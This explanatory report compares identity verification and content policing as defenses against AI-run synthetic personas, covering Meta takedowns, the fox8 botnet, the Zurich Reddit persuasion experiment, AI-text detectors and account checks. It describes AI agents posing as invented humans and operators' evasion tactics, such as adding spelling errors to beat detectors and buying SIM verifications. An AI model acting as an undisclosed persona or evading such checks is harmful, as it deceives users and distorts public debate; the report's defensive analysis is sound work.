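# Identity verification versus content policing as defenses against synthetic personas

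## What is a synthetic persona, and where can a platform stop one?

A synthetic persona is an online account that presents itself as an independent person but is controlled by software or by someone who runs many such accounts. It has a name, a face and often a life story that belong to nobody. Operators use these accounts to sell products, prepare frauds and make political opinions look more popular than they are. Before generative AI, somebody had to write the posts, or the accounts repeated the same few lines and were easy to spot. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of software behind ChatGPT, can write fresh text in character and answer people who reply.

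Platforms have two broad defenses. Account-level controls include identity verification, which ties an account to a particular legal person, limits on how fast the account can post, and records of where it came from. Content policing applies to posts, which a platform can label, demote or remove because of what they say or how they were made. Most platforms use both. The two defenses differ most when a persona's posts all comply with the rules.

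Some practices resemble synthetic personas but need different treatment. A labelled bot, for example, is an automated account that is openly disclosed as one. The fact-checking agent in *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) commented on YouTube from an account whose description identified it as an AI. YouTube removed many of its first comments, which its developers attributed to either the links or the disclosure. The comments got through once the developers dropped the links and waited several hours between posts, a workaround that operators of undisclosed bots could also use.

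A sockpuppet is a false extra identity that a person writes by hand, say to praise their own book. Synthetic personas differ from sockpuppets in scale, so somebody who runs dozens of sockpuppets is running synthetic personas. Impersonation copies a real person, who can complain and prove their identity with a document, whereas a synthetic persona copies nobody who could complain. Scammers seem to have noticed the advantage of obscurity. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reports in its *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) that operators who used to copy global celebrities increasingly pose as local doctors, soldiers and financial advisers, whose identities a victim finds harder to check.

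Many real people write with AI. The speaker is real and only the wording comes from a machine, so a tool that detects machine-made text cannot distinguish these people from synthetic personas.

### Sybil attacks

A lawful opinion from a synthetic persona usually breaks no content rule. Suppose an account posing as a resident argues that a city should cancel a new tram line. The post would be allowed if a real resident had written it, and only the author's identity is false. One such account does little damage, because one opinion among a hundred carries little weight.

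Synthetic personas do damage through their numbers. In what computer scientists call a Sybil attack, one operator gains influence by controlling many identities that a system counts as separate people. Likes, follower counts, star ratings and trending lists all rely on each account representing roughly one person. Suppose 100 residents comment on a thread and 30 of them want the tram line cancelled. If an operator adds 40 personas on that side, 70 out of 140 commenters appear to want it cancelled, and the town looks evenly divided. If the site knew that the 40 accounts had one owner, the count would be 31 out of 101. A moderator who read the 40 comments one by one might find nothing to remove.

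This is why Meta's enforcement against coordinated inauthentic behaviour is, in the company's words, "rooted in deceptive behavior and coordination, not the content posted". Meta uses the term for networks of accounts that work together while misleading others about who they are.

### From sign-up to removal

In 2026 Meta removed an Instagram profile for "Ani", supposedly a 25-year-old who divided her time between Berlin and Yerevan and promised honest opinions about Armenia. Meta thinks AI probably generated her. It attributes the network behind her to ANO Dialog, a Russian state-linked organisation that was trying to sway Armenia's June 2026 election, partly through Armenians abroad. Meta has not published the history of Ani's account, but any such account goes through much the same stages, and other operations in Meta's report show what they are.

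At sign-up, a platform can use account-level controls such as requiring a phone number, an identity document or a selfie video, and capping registrations from one device. Operators prepare for these controls. One Russian network registered with phone numbers from the countries where its personas supposedly lived, and hid its location behind proxy servers. Content policing can examine only a name and a picture at this stage, but occasionally that is enough. Meta disabled about 575,000 mostly dormant Facebook accounts, created predominantly in Pakistan, partly because a script had produced Hindi names that no native speaker would use.

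Those accounts had hardly posted. Meta believes their creator was stockpiling them to let them age before use, since older accounts arouse less suspicion. Other operators build a history by posting. A network aimed at Hungary ran Pages that posted legitimate news, some for months, and then renamed them all at once just before its campaign. Content policing is weakest at this stage because dormant accounts have no posts to review and the others have posted only harmless material. A platform can still check profile photos for theft or AI generation. It can also treat a sudden change of name, device or country as a reason to verify the account holder again.

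Content policing has the most material once the persona starts posting, because a platform can then compare text, images and links with its rules or run them through a detector. But if the post is a permitted opinion in fluent German, the platform can only check whether a machine wrote it, which doesn't settle whether Ani is a real person. Platforms can also use account-level controls at this stage, including rate limits and comparisons between accounts. In a gift-card fraud involving more than 500,000 accounts and Pages, Meta found that a small number of devices were behind a disproportionate share of the accounts.

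Most people will see Ani's posts only if the platform's recommendation system picks them, and such systems rely on signals like comments and likes. An Israeli influence-for-hire operation exploited this by running clusters of automated accounts that used AI to write relevant comments under its main accounts' posts, a tactic its operators called "Mother-Child". The platform can demote the boosted post, which is a content control, or stop counting comments and likes from suspect accounts, which is an account-level control. The second seems to me the better fit for this tactic, since demotion leaves the commenting accounts free to boost the next post.

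If a platform deletes a post, the operator can publish another under the same persona. Disabling the account removes its accumulated history, and disabling every linked account removes more. Operators come back even after that. Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that Meta first reported in 2022, went quiet for more than a month from late January 2026 and returned in March with Hungary as a new target.

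### Three cases

An early LLM-driven botnet was discovered on Twitter in 2023 because its operator carelessly let the accounts post ChatGPT's refusals, which included a stock phrase about being an AI language model. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched for the phrase and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 of the accounts by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's output. Among the others, they repeatedly found links to the same three dubious websites. They then collected all 1,140 accounts that linked to any of the three and named the network fox8 after one of the sites.

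Individually, the fox8 accounts looked ordinary. They had 74 followers on average, most were over seven years old, and many posted stolen selfies. They mainly promoted cryptocurrency. They looked odd only in how they interacted with each other. Any two of them were about twelve times as likely to have replied to each other as two accounts in a comparison group.

Botometer, a widely used bot-scoring tool, rated nearly all the fox8 accounts human, and the AI-text detector GPTZero gave their tweets scores near zero. OpenAI's text classifier did better on a test set that was half fox8 accounts and half known humans. But when applied to 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts, it flagged 815. Yang and Menczer inspected the 250 highest scorers and found only a few that looked suspicious. Very short tweets such as "thank you" could raise a score. The search that found fox8 could only detect operators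 who had failed to filter out one phrase, so it does not show how many more careful networks existed.

Researchers from the University of Zurich were much more careful. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they ran 34 undisclosed accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. The forum bans undisclosed AI content. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the method. LLMs wrote sixteen candidate replies to each post, another LLM chose the best in a tournament, and the winning reply went up after a random delay. In one version of the experiment, a further model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts, and the reply was tailored to those guesses.

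Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the 1,532 comments in the released archive adopted an identity in the first person. The forum's moderators listed a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter among the invented identities, in a notice archived as the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025). Nearly 65% of the comments relied on supposed personal experience and only 4% on formal credentials. Personal experience is harder for a moderator to check than a credential, for which they can at least request proof.

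Reddit's automated spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts from other users without notice. The figure comes from the researchers, 404 Media reported in *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. The other 13 match the moderators' list of accounts still active when they went public. Stopping 62% is respectable against a careful operator, but the count doesn't show when each ban came or what triggered it, and an account can post a good deal before a filter reacts. The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers wrote to them after it had ended. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, responded with an account-level plan in which outside services would check that users are human without Reddit learning their names, 9to5Mac reported.

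By 2026, AI had become routine in the influence networks that Meta removes. Meta identified some generative AI in every coordinated network in its August report. It uses the phrase "full-stack synthetic personas" for accounts whose profile photos, videos, biographies and supporting documents all come from AI and fit together. The leading example was a Russian network that invented a think tank, the "International Burke Institute". Its nonexistent analysts spoke to camera on Instagram, and its operators placed research papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic hosting sites. Four of the networks give a sense of scale:

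| Origin and target | What Meta removed | Approximate followers | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, for hire; France, the UK and others | 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages, 1,044 Instagram accounts | 32,500 (Pages), 248,000 (Instagram) | Automated comments to boost the main accounts |
| Iran; United States | 4 Facebook accounts, 31 Instagram accounts | 79,400 (Instagram) | Some of the posted content |
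| ANO Dialog, Russia; Armenia and Armenians abroad | 25 Facebook accounts, 13 Pages, 13 Instagram accounts | 9,600 (Pages), 10,400 (Instagram) | Personas with matching photos and videos |
| Russia, "Burke Institute"; mainly France | 7 Facebook accounts, 9 Pages, 8 Instagram accounts | 200 (Pages), 200 (Instagram) | Photos, videos, biographies, research articles |

The most elaborate personas drew the fewest followers, while an operation that relied on crude automated commenters drew the most. Follower counts are a poor measure of influence, since some followers may be fake and real ones may not be persuaded. Still, these cases don't suggest that a more elaborate persona automatically finds an audience.

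Meta concludes that behavioural detection still works against AI-enabled networks, because behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts exposed the ones it caught. This evidence doesn't cover any networks Meta missed, and Meta found the Burke Institute only after OpenAI passed on information.

### The argument from false consensus

If single posts are often lawful and single personas are often ignored, the case for worrying has to rest on what many personas do together. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) make that case in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in *Science*. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

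They argue that people base their opinions partly on what others around them seem to think, often more than on evidence. This is frequently sensible, because a crowd's pooled judgement can beat an expert's if its members judge independently. A swarm supplies voices that look independent but come from one source. It can place them in communities that normally disagree, so that readers see support from every side and mistake it for a grassroots consensus. Readers then give the agreement more weight than it deserves and pass it on. No individual post has to be false for this to work, so checking facts post by post would miss it.

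The argument is weakest on whether such campaigns reach and influence enough people. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that when Russia's Internet Research Agency ran its human-staffed operation on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that human operators were slow and expensive and could not test and revise messages quickly, and that AI removes those limits. This is a forecast, and they describe the harms as "conditional claims that may materialize".

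They report a narrower set of developments as already observed. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. LLMs have shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings. A pro-Kremlin network called "Pravda" copies articles across hundreds of domains, apparently to get the text into AI training data. Their forecasts include one adversary running thousands of personas, swarms running millions of small message tests, and doubts about courts and election commissions so widespread that "emergency" measures become acceptable.

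Part of the forecast has since come true. In August 2026 Meta wrote that it had not yet seen hostile actors use autonomous agents extensively at scale. In September a New York Times investigation found groups in China, Iran and Israel using open-source AI to run thousands of autonomous bots, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary (*NYT*). ChinaTechNews' *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026) adds that the agents create accounts, post and coordinate with limited human input. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but considers their influence on the public an open question.

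Schroeder and colleagues propose a long list of remedies:

- Platforms should run continuous detectors for improbable coordination, under public audit, and researchers should test the detectors against simulated swarms.
- Users should have optional "AI shields" that label, down-rank or hide posts that probably come from a swarm.
- Platforms should adopt stronger proof of origin, such as passkeys (cryptographic keys that a user's device or account provider holds) and shared reputation standards. Verified users could still post anonymously, with periodic rechecks and perhaps a symbolic fee.
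- Platforms should pay nothing for swarm content, discount synthetic engagement in rankings and publish audited figures on bot traffic. App stores and advertising markets could drop those that refuse.
- Companies should disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated behaviour, leave room to correct mistakes, and give independent researchers access to data.
- An "AI Influence Observatory" of academic, non-governmental and multilateral bodies should pool evidence and publish verified incident reports.
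- AI laboratories should submit their models to standard tests of persuasive power.
- Openly labelled defensive agents could post counter-messages where somebody has verified manipulation, and "prebunking" campaigns could teach people the tactics in advance.

Most of the defenses Schroeder and colleagues propose act on accounts, coordination or money, so that nobody has to be the arbiter of truth. They don't expect these defenses to stop all manipulation. Genuine grassroots movements also post in bursts, and a swarm could learn to imitate one. They call proof that a user is human "no panacea", since millions of people lack identification, thieves can hijack verified accounts, and dissidents depend on anonymity. They say they aim to make manipulation costlier and riskier for the operator.

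### How easily people build persuasive bots

A wargame in Australia tested the claim that small teams can now do this work. *On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes a four-week competition in which 108 student teams from 18 universities built bots to influence a fictional presidential election. They competed on a purpose-built social network with 4,000 simulated citizens, each an LLM with its own demographic profile, opinions and vote. The teams' bots produced 7,068,206 posts, about 60% of everything on the platform.

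Half of the students who answered the closing survey agreed that building a bot had been easy, although 75% of respondents before the game had never used a social media platform's official programming interface. Only 83 students answered the closing survey, compared with 256 at the start. Most were technical students, and those without Python programming experience found it harder. Several teams switched from subtle influence to spam when they saw that the scoring rewarded volume. Others split their bots into "attractors" and "boosters". Professional operators divide the work in the same way. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes an Iranian network of "creator" personas and "amplifiers".

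The bots may also have decided the election. UNSW's *Queensland team wins Capture the Narrative event* (2025) reports that the candidate Victor Hawthorne won with 51.28% of the vote, and that his rival Marina Castillo won with 50.5% in a rerun without the teams' bots. This swing of about 1.8 points is limited evidence of the bots' influence. The voters were language models, and people may respond differently. The organisers had also assigned equal numbers of teams to each candidate, so the swing reflects the difference between the effects of the two sides' bots. Finally, the comparison rests on one run and one rerun. If each of the 4,000 citizens had voted by an independent coin toss, two identical elections would differ by at least that much about one time in nine.

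Each student team could also run up to 40 bot accounts through an official interface, with a code template to start from. Unlike real operators, the students never had to get a fake account past a sign-up check or keep it active for months. Meta still regards those defences as the main bottleneck for operators who use AI on its platforms, but it does not expect to keep this advantage indefinitely.

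## How well can content policing detect machine-made personas?

An operator who gets an account past the sign-up checks still has to post, and the platform can read everything the account writes. Moderators can check whether a machine wrote a post, or whether the post breaks a rule regardless of who wrote it. AI-text detectors help only with the first check. Most platform rules don't concern authorship, so even a perfect detector would be of limited use.

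### How detectors work

Many detectors are classifiers, which developers train on known human-written and model-written texts to tell the two apart. A classifier may use features its developers chose, such as sentence length or variety of vocabulary, or it may be a small language model that learns its own features from the raw text. Either way, it learns differences between its training examples that may not hold for other texts.

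Other detectors need no training examples. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and usually choosing one of the likelier ones. A detector can therefore run a model over a finished text and work out how probable each word was, given the words before it. The standard summary is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(word | earlier words))

Here N is the number of words, and the sum runs over all of them. If the model gave every word a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20. Low perplexity means the text is predictable, which suggests a machine wrote it.

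Perplexity alone is misleading, because some subjects call for surprising words no matter who writes about them. A detector called Binoculars corrects for this with two similar models. It measures how surprising the text is to one model, then divides that by how surprising the other model's predictions at the same points are to the first. Machine-written text tends to have a low ratio. Fast-DetectGPT compares the words in the text with alternatives a model might have chosen in the same places. If the actual words are consistently more probable than the typical alternative, a machine probably wrote them.

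Moderators can also use a large language model (LLM) to detect machine-written text, most simply by showing it a post and asking whether a machine wrote it. A detector called GECScore instead has an LLM correct the text's grammar, then measures how much changed. People make more small mistakes than LLMs do, so a text that comes back almost unchanged is more likely to be machine-written.

All of these methods add up weak evidence over many words, so short posts provide little evidence. Editing also weakens the methods. An operator can ask for a few spelling mistakes, which would undermine the proofreading test, or swap in rarer words, which raises the perplexity. New models are a problem because classifiers are trained on text from older ones, and because the probability tests use one model to stand in for another that may write quite differently. Watermarks, which developers build into a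 model's text, avoid some of this guesswork, but only if the operator uses a model that has them.

### A detector trained on imitated users

Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* that OpenAI withdrew its own classifier because it could not reliably distinguish AI-written text from human writing. They thought training data was a large part of the problem. Most earlier datasets contained generic AI text or paraphrases of existing posts, whereas somebody running a persona would have a model write as a particular character in a particular conversation. So they generated their own data that way.

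The researchers started with real discussions on Reddit and Telegram. The Reddit messages come from 20 subreddits (topic forums) in 15 languages and date from October 2018 or earlier, before chatbots could have written them. The Telegram messages, which they downloaded in April 2025, come from 16 public chats in 13 languages. Together, the two sets cover 17 languages, including Arabic, Japanese, Persian and Ukrainian. The researchers sampled up to 200 people per community, all of whom had taken part in at least 15 threads.

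They then had LLMs impersonate each person. One model read up to ten of the person's older conversations and wrote a short profile, covering their languages and the topics they felt positive or negative about. Another model received the profile and the current thread, and had to reply as that person, at the point where the person had really replied and at about the same length. The researchers ran this with and without the five old threads that a search found most similar to the current one, using two open-weight generators, Gemma 3n (8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (235 billion). They removed curly quotation marks and long dashes unless the person had used them. This produced 263,594 pairs of a real message and an imitation, based on 6,326 people.

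Trokhymovych and colleagues used these pairs to train three small multilingual language models as classifiers, plus a simpler classifier based on hand-picked linguistic features. They tested all four on messages from people who were not in the training data, and on the 2023 fox8 botnet, which was also absent from it. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. They scored each account by averaging the scores of its messages.

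| Detector | Single messages, imitated users | Single messages, fox8 | Whole accounts, fox8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, trained on the imitations | 0.961 | 0.720 | 0.989 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, trained on the imitations | 0.969 | 0.714 | 0.972 |
| Gemma 3, trained on the imitations | 0.964 | 0.722 | 0.941 |
| Linguistic features, trained on the imitations | 0.858 | 0.602 | 0.907 |
| OSM-Det, an earlier English-language classifier | 0.603 | 0.620 | 0.861 |
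| Classifier trained on MultiSocial, mostly paraphrased posts | 0.700 | 0.582 | 0.744 |
| GECScore | 0.646 | 0.593 | 0.811 |
| Binoculars | 0.665 | 0.550 | 0.688 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.681 | 0.543 | 0.672 |

The three language-model classifiers trained on the imitations beat every earlier detector in all three columns, but on single real-world messages the gain is modest, from 0.62 to 0.72. The linguistic-features classifier scored slightly below OSM-Det on those messages. The earlier classifiers' high laboratory scores did not carry over to fox8. OSM-Det scored 0.999 on the kind of data it was built from but 0.620 on fox8, and the MultiSocial classifier dropped from 0.974 to 0.582.

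Whole accounts are much easier to classify than single messages, because errors on individual messages partly cancel out. With 20 messages per account, the mBERT classifier reaches about 0.97. If scores followed bell curves and messages were independent evidence, averaging 20 messages would raise the single-message score of 0.72 to more than 0.99. The shortfall suggests that some people consistently write a bit like the bots, or some bots a bit like people, and more messages from the same account don't correct for this.

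In the imitation data, machine-written messages were also harder to detect when they were short, when a larger model wrote them, or when the model could see how the person had replied in similar threads. The XLM-RoBERTa classifier scored 0.920 on messages of up to 50 characters and 0.990 on those over 150. Fast-DetectGPT fell from 0.737 on the small generator's text to 0.629 on the large one's, while XLM-RoBERTa fell only from 0.978 to 0.961. Giving the generator the person's past replies lowered XLM-RoBERTa's score from 0.986 to 0.953.

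Trokhymovych and colleagues acknowledge that fox8 is a limited test. Its bots date from before AI text reached its current quality, and they were relatively easy to spot because their operator had let them post ChatGPT's refusals. The researchers warn that detectors that do well on fox8 may perform badly against more advanced bots. They also did not test generators specially trained to impersonate one user. The Reddit messages date from 2018, which guarantees that people wrote them but also means that nobody polished them with a chatbot, as many people now do.

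### Why most flags can be wrong

To decide what to do with a flagged post, a moderator needs to know the detector's precision, the share of flagged items that break the rule. A high AUC does not guarantee high precision, because precision depends on how common personas are as well as on the detector.

Suppose that 1% of posts come from personas, and that a detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 posts, 100 come from personas and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 198 of the other 9,900. Only 95 of the 293 flagged posts, or 32%, come from personas. If 10% of posts come from personas, the same detector catches 950 and wrongly flags 180, so 84% of its flags are right. In general:

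precision = (prevalence × catch rate) / (prevalence × catch rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

If 1% of posts come from personas, the detector would have to cut its false-positive rate from 2% to about 0.1% for 90% of its flags to be correct.

The detector in this example is also better than any in the table. If the scores of people and bots follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.989 would wrongly flag about 5.5% of people when set to catch 95% of bots. If 1% of accounts were personas, only about 15% of its flags would be right. The best classifiers reached an AUC of 0.72 on single fox8 messages, and at that level, catching 95% of bot posts would mean flagging roughly four out of five human posts. Real score distributions are messier, so these figures are only rough guides.

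Small error rates also add up. Someone who writes 100 posts a year, each with an independent 2% chance of a false flag, has an 87% chance of at least one that year. A platform that punished people for a single flag would eventually punish most of its active members.

*Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (Gilbert, 2026) puts AI-generated content at around 5% on Reddit and as much as 40% on LinkedIn. About 71% of the example detector's flags would be correct at 5% prevalence, and 97% at 40%. But the detector flags AI text, so on LinkedIn many of its flags would fall on real people who had a chatbot draft their post. The prevalence estimates are also uncertain. Gilbert's 16% figure for the whole internet comes from the company behind the GPTZero detector, so it is subject to that detector's errors.

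A platform can get higher precision from the same detector by running it only on accounts that are already more likely to be personas. If another signal, such as a batch of registrations from one device, narrows the pool to a group in which 10% of accounts are personas, precision rises from 32% to 84%. This works only if the two signals make different mistakes. Both could wrongly flag a new member who writes stilted English and shares a library computer.

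### Can people do better?

Human review is the usual safeguard against false flags. Trokhymovych and colleagues say that nobody should use their models to ban accounts automatically and that a person should review any punishment. But a reviewer needs evidence, and rereading fluent text that expresses a lawful opinion provides little.

A peer-reviewed 2025 study by Fiedler and Döpke used excerpts from German theses to test whether people identify AI text better than software does. Trokhymovych and colleagues cite it as evidence that AI text has become hard to tell from human writing. Comments may be even harder to judge, since they are typically much shorter than a thesis excerpt. The Zurich experiment on r/changemyview also suggests that detection is hard, because no member's suspicions stopped it, although this doesn't measure how well individuals can guess.

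Human reviewers' mistakes may also depend on a profile's apparent demographic identity. Mink and colleagues found significant bias of this kind among people who moderated deepfake LinkedIn profiles, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). Adding a human reviewer can therefore replace a machine's errors with different ones.

A test for predictable wording is likely to disadvantage real people who write plainly or follow a template, including many who write in a second language. Error rates also vary between languages. The XLM-RoBERTa classifier scored only 0.733 in Chinese but at least 0.93 in the other sixteen languages. Under the bell-curve assumption, a setting that caught 95% of AI messages would wrongly flag about 11% of human messages in English and more than three quarters in Chinese.

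A mistaken ban can also do damage beyond the account itself. In *On Being Officially Classed as a Robot*, a blogger describes how Reddit banned their account as a bot, and how they then had to replace the links to their Reddit posts throughout their site with archived copies. They conclude that people who use a free, largely automated service have no meaningful power in the relationship. Ordinary users also accuse each other, and Tech Brew reports that a few commenters in any busy Reddit thread will be accusing others of using ChatGPT.

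People seem better at noticing patterns across an account or a forum than at judging a single text. Reddit moderators told 404 Media that covert marketers build accounts with posting histories and natural-looking engagement, then mention brands in busy threads at well-chosen moments. According to Mashable's *AI is fueling Reddit's spam problem*, catching them increasingly depends on recognising such patterns rather than on any automated system. Gilbert, who moderates the history forum r/AskHistorians, thinks volunteer moderators are one reason Reddit has much less AI content than LinkedIn. That is plausible, though the two sites differ in many other ways, including why people post there.

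### What platform rules forbid

A detector is useful to a platform only if the platform has a rule that the detector's results help it apply. Gao and colleagues collected policy pages, help pages and announcements from 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025. Just over two-thirds of the platforms explicitly described how they govern AI-generated content, and the rest relied on their general rules. Most focused on applying existing content rules to AI material and on disclosing or labelling it. Gao and colleagues also found AI-specific restrictions, limits on earning money from AI content, safeguards on platforms' own AI tools, and resources that help users understand or control the AI content in their feeds.

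Few of these measures are aimed at personas. Whether a rule covers a persona's lawful opinion depends on what it forbids:

| What the rule forbids | Example | What a moderator has to establish | Does it cover a persona's lawful opinion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated deception about who runs accounts | Meta's rule on coordinated inauthentic behaviour | Who controls the accounts and that they work together | Yes, if the persona belongs to a network |
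| Spam | Reddit's site-wide ban | Repeated or unsolicited mass posting | Only if the operator posts in bulk |
| Unlabelled AI media | Disclosure rules on many platforms | That AI made the image, video or audio | Usually only its pictures and videos |
| AI-written text | Bans in individual subreddits | That a machine wrote the words | Yes, but also real people's AI-assisted posts |

AI-text detectors give direct evidence of a violation only when the rule bans AI text. They give at best a hint of deception, because a persona's operator might write by hand and an honest member might use AI.

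According to Tech Brew, Reddit has no blanket policy on AI content, so an AI-written post is allowed unless it breaks another rule, such as the ban on spam. Individual communities can set stricter rules, and many require disclosure or prohibit AI content entirely. On October 24, 2026, r/opensource, where developers present free software, banned AI content. Popular AI (2026), in *Reddit's open-source AI ban is punishing the independent developers*, complains that the ban also covers AI-translated posts. The same rules set conditions on a project's age, its number of contributors and its creator's command of English. After a backlash, the moderators promised to revisit the rules.

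A ban on machine-written text penalizes people who are honest about using it. A developer in Brazil who says that a model translated the post loses access, while the operator of an invented developer keeps access by not mentioning the model. A detector would not distinguish the two, because both posts contain machine-written text.

### Reddit's campaign against covert marketing

Reddit's own systems look for covert promotion rather than AI authorship. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini draw heavily on Reddit, partly because people trust it as a source of unfiltered opinion. Marketers therefore plant posts there, hoping a chatbot will repeat them as real customers' views, a practice they call generative engine optimisation. Synthetic personas suit this because the praise has to appear to come from somebody with no stake in the product.

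In July 2026 Reddit announced that its improved systems had caught 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day in the first quarter, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026). The systems check signals starting at account creation, and LLMs then check the accounts that get through for what Reddit calls "highly subtle, coordinated patterns of fake behavior and artificial hype". Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* reports that Reddit also revokes nearly two million inauthentic votes a day and makes suspicious automated accounts prove that a human runs them.

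Reddit said that users' exposure to spam had fallen by 20%. The Star and Social Media Today say the drop was from a year earlier, but Engadget says it was from the previous three months. The number of posts caught is even harder to interpret, because the count alone doesn't show why it grew. Reddit attributes the growth to better tools and not to a meaningful increase in spam, while Social Media Today takes Reddit's figures as a sign of significantly more inauthentic activity.

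Social Media Today also reports that Reddit has reduced its false positives by more than 40%. The benefit depends on the original rate. If the detector in the worked example cut its false-positive rate from 2% to 1.2%, its precision at 1% prevalence would rise from 32% to 44%, and more than half of its flags would still be wrong.

Marketers have adapted to moderation. The Star quotes Shanzila Ahmed, whose agency ReachLLM has got ChatGPT to cite Reddit posts, in some cases within a day of publication. Reddit has since removed some of these posts, so Ahmed keeps publishing new ones to replace them. Removing a post does little against this tactic if a chatbot has already picked it up. Some of her customers have also created their own specialist subreddits, which they moderate themselves.

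Reddit depends on moderators for much of its policing. They accounted for more than 52% of post and comment removals in the second half of 2025. Reddit is now giving them Rules Hub, which uses a language model to check whether a post matches the intent of a subreddit's rule. The older AutoModerator tool mostly searches for particular words and patterns. Moderators choose whether Rules Hub flags a suspected violation or removes it automatically (Horne, 2026, *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*). More than 700 communities have tested the tool, and Reddit plans to offer it more widely later in 2026.

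A model judge of this kind is more flexible than an AI-text detector because it can apply a rule against undisclosed promotion even to a post that a person wrote. But the evidence it needs is often missing from the post. A sentence recommending a brand of running shoes looks the same whether a satisfied runner or a marketer wrote it, and the difference may show only when someone compares the account's other posts, or several accounts that recommend the same shoes.

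### The case for content policing

There are still good reasons to police content. A platform can do it without asking anybody for a passport or a face scan. It can start immediately with hundreds of millions of existing accounts, including those of people who have no documents or have good reason not to show them. Outsiders can do it too. Trokhymovych and colleagues note that platforms have made it harder for researchers to get the account data that older bot detectors used, whereas a text-only detector needs only the posts.

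Verification also does nothing about a real person who breaks the rules. A verified user can run an investment scam, post threats or sell their account to somebody who will. According to Engadget, Reddit says it now acts on hate and violence in English text within five seconds of detecting it. It doesn't need to know who the author is to do that. This is a strong argument for rules against harmful content but a much weaker one for detecting AI authorship, because a threat is no more acceptable when a human wrote it.

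Content policing's privacy advantage over identity verification is smaller in practice than in principle. In 2021 a fault in Reddit's moderation system exposed some of its internal spam log to a volunteer moderator, who later described it in *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals* (lyra, 2026). One entry, for a comment the system removed, lists a spam score of about 0.73 for the text, but also records that the account was less than two hours old, had negative karma (Reddit's measure of reputation) and had drawn four reports. It also includes the user's internet provider, email domain, browser version and language settings. Reddit's systems have changed since then.

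None of those details names the user, but together they reveal much more than the comment does. A filter could ignore them and analyze only the text, as the detectors in the table do. But Trokhymovych and colleagues expect that activity data would make their detectors significantly more accurate, so a platform that checks only text to protect its users' privacy would probably miss more personas or wrongly flag more people.

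## What do common account checks prove, and how do fake accounts pass them?

The text of a post rarely shows who wrote it, so a platform can check the account holder instead. Almost every site does this at sign-up, if only by emailing a link. Stronger checks take longer, cost more and collect more about the user, but a more intrusive check does not always give better evidence of whether an account belongs to a synthetic persona.

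### What each check shows

An account check can show that the user controls something, such as an inbox or a phone. It can also show that a living person is present now, that this person has no other account on the site, or that the account belongs to a particular legal person. A limit of one account per person is the biggest obstacle for an operator with many personas, but the common checks enforce it only if the site also compares each new user with everyone it has already accepted.

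| Check | What the user controls | Person present now? | One account per person? | Legal identity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email link | An inbox | No | No | No |
| Code sent to a phone | A phone number, at least briefly | No | No | No, though the phone company may know it |
| Payment | A card or payment account | No | No | No, though the bank may know it |
| Passkey | A cryptographic key | Probably | No | No |
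| Liveness check | A camera | Yes, if the system catches fakes | Only if the site compares faces across accounts | No |
| Identity document with face match | A document | Yes, if it includes a liveness check | Only if the site compares documents or faces across accounts | Yes, if the document is genuine |

Email checks do very little against personas. Anyone can open another inbox for free, and the owner of a web domain can create as many addresses as they like. The check mainly gives the site a way to contact the user and restore a lost account.

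### The price of a phone number

Phone numbers are harder to multiply because each one needs a SIM card or a contract with a telecoms company, so most large platforms text a code to new users. An industry has grown up to get around this check. Its vendors run farms of thousands of real and virtual SIM cards and sell the codes they receive to customers who want fake accounts.

Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues at Cambridge track the prices in the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which they introduced in *Science* in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025). They identified 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and focused on the ten busiest. A script collects price and stock for each combination of platform and country from four of these at a time. According to the index's *Methodology*, the team favoured vendors that publish both figures openly, and its averages give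 more weight to offers with more stock. The study covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms over the year to July 2025.

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives these averages for one text-message verification:

| Country | Price | Platform | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
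| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Russia | $0.08 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| | | Meta, Grindr, Shopify | $0.08 |

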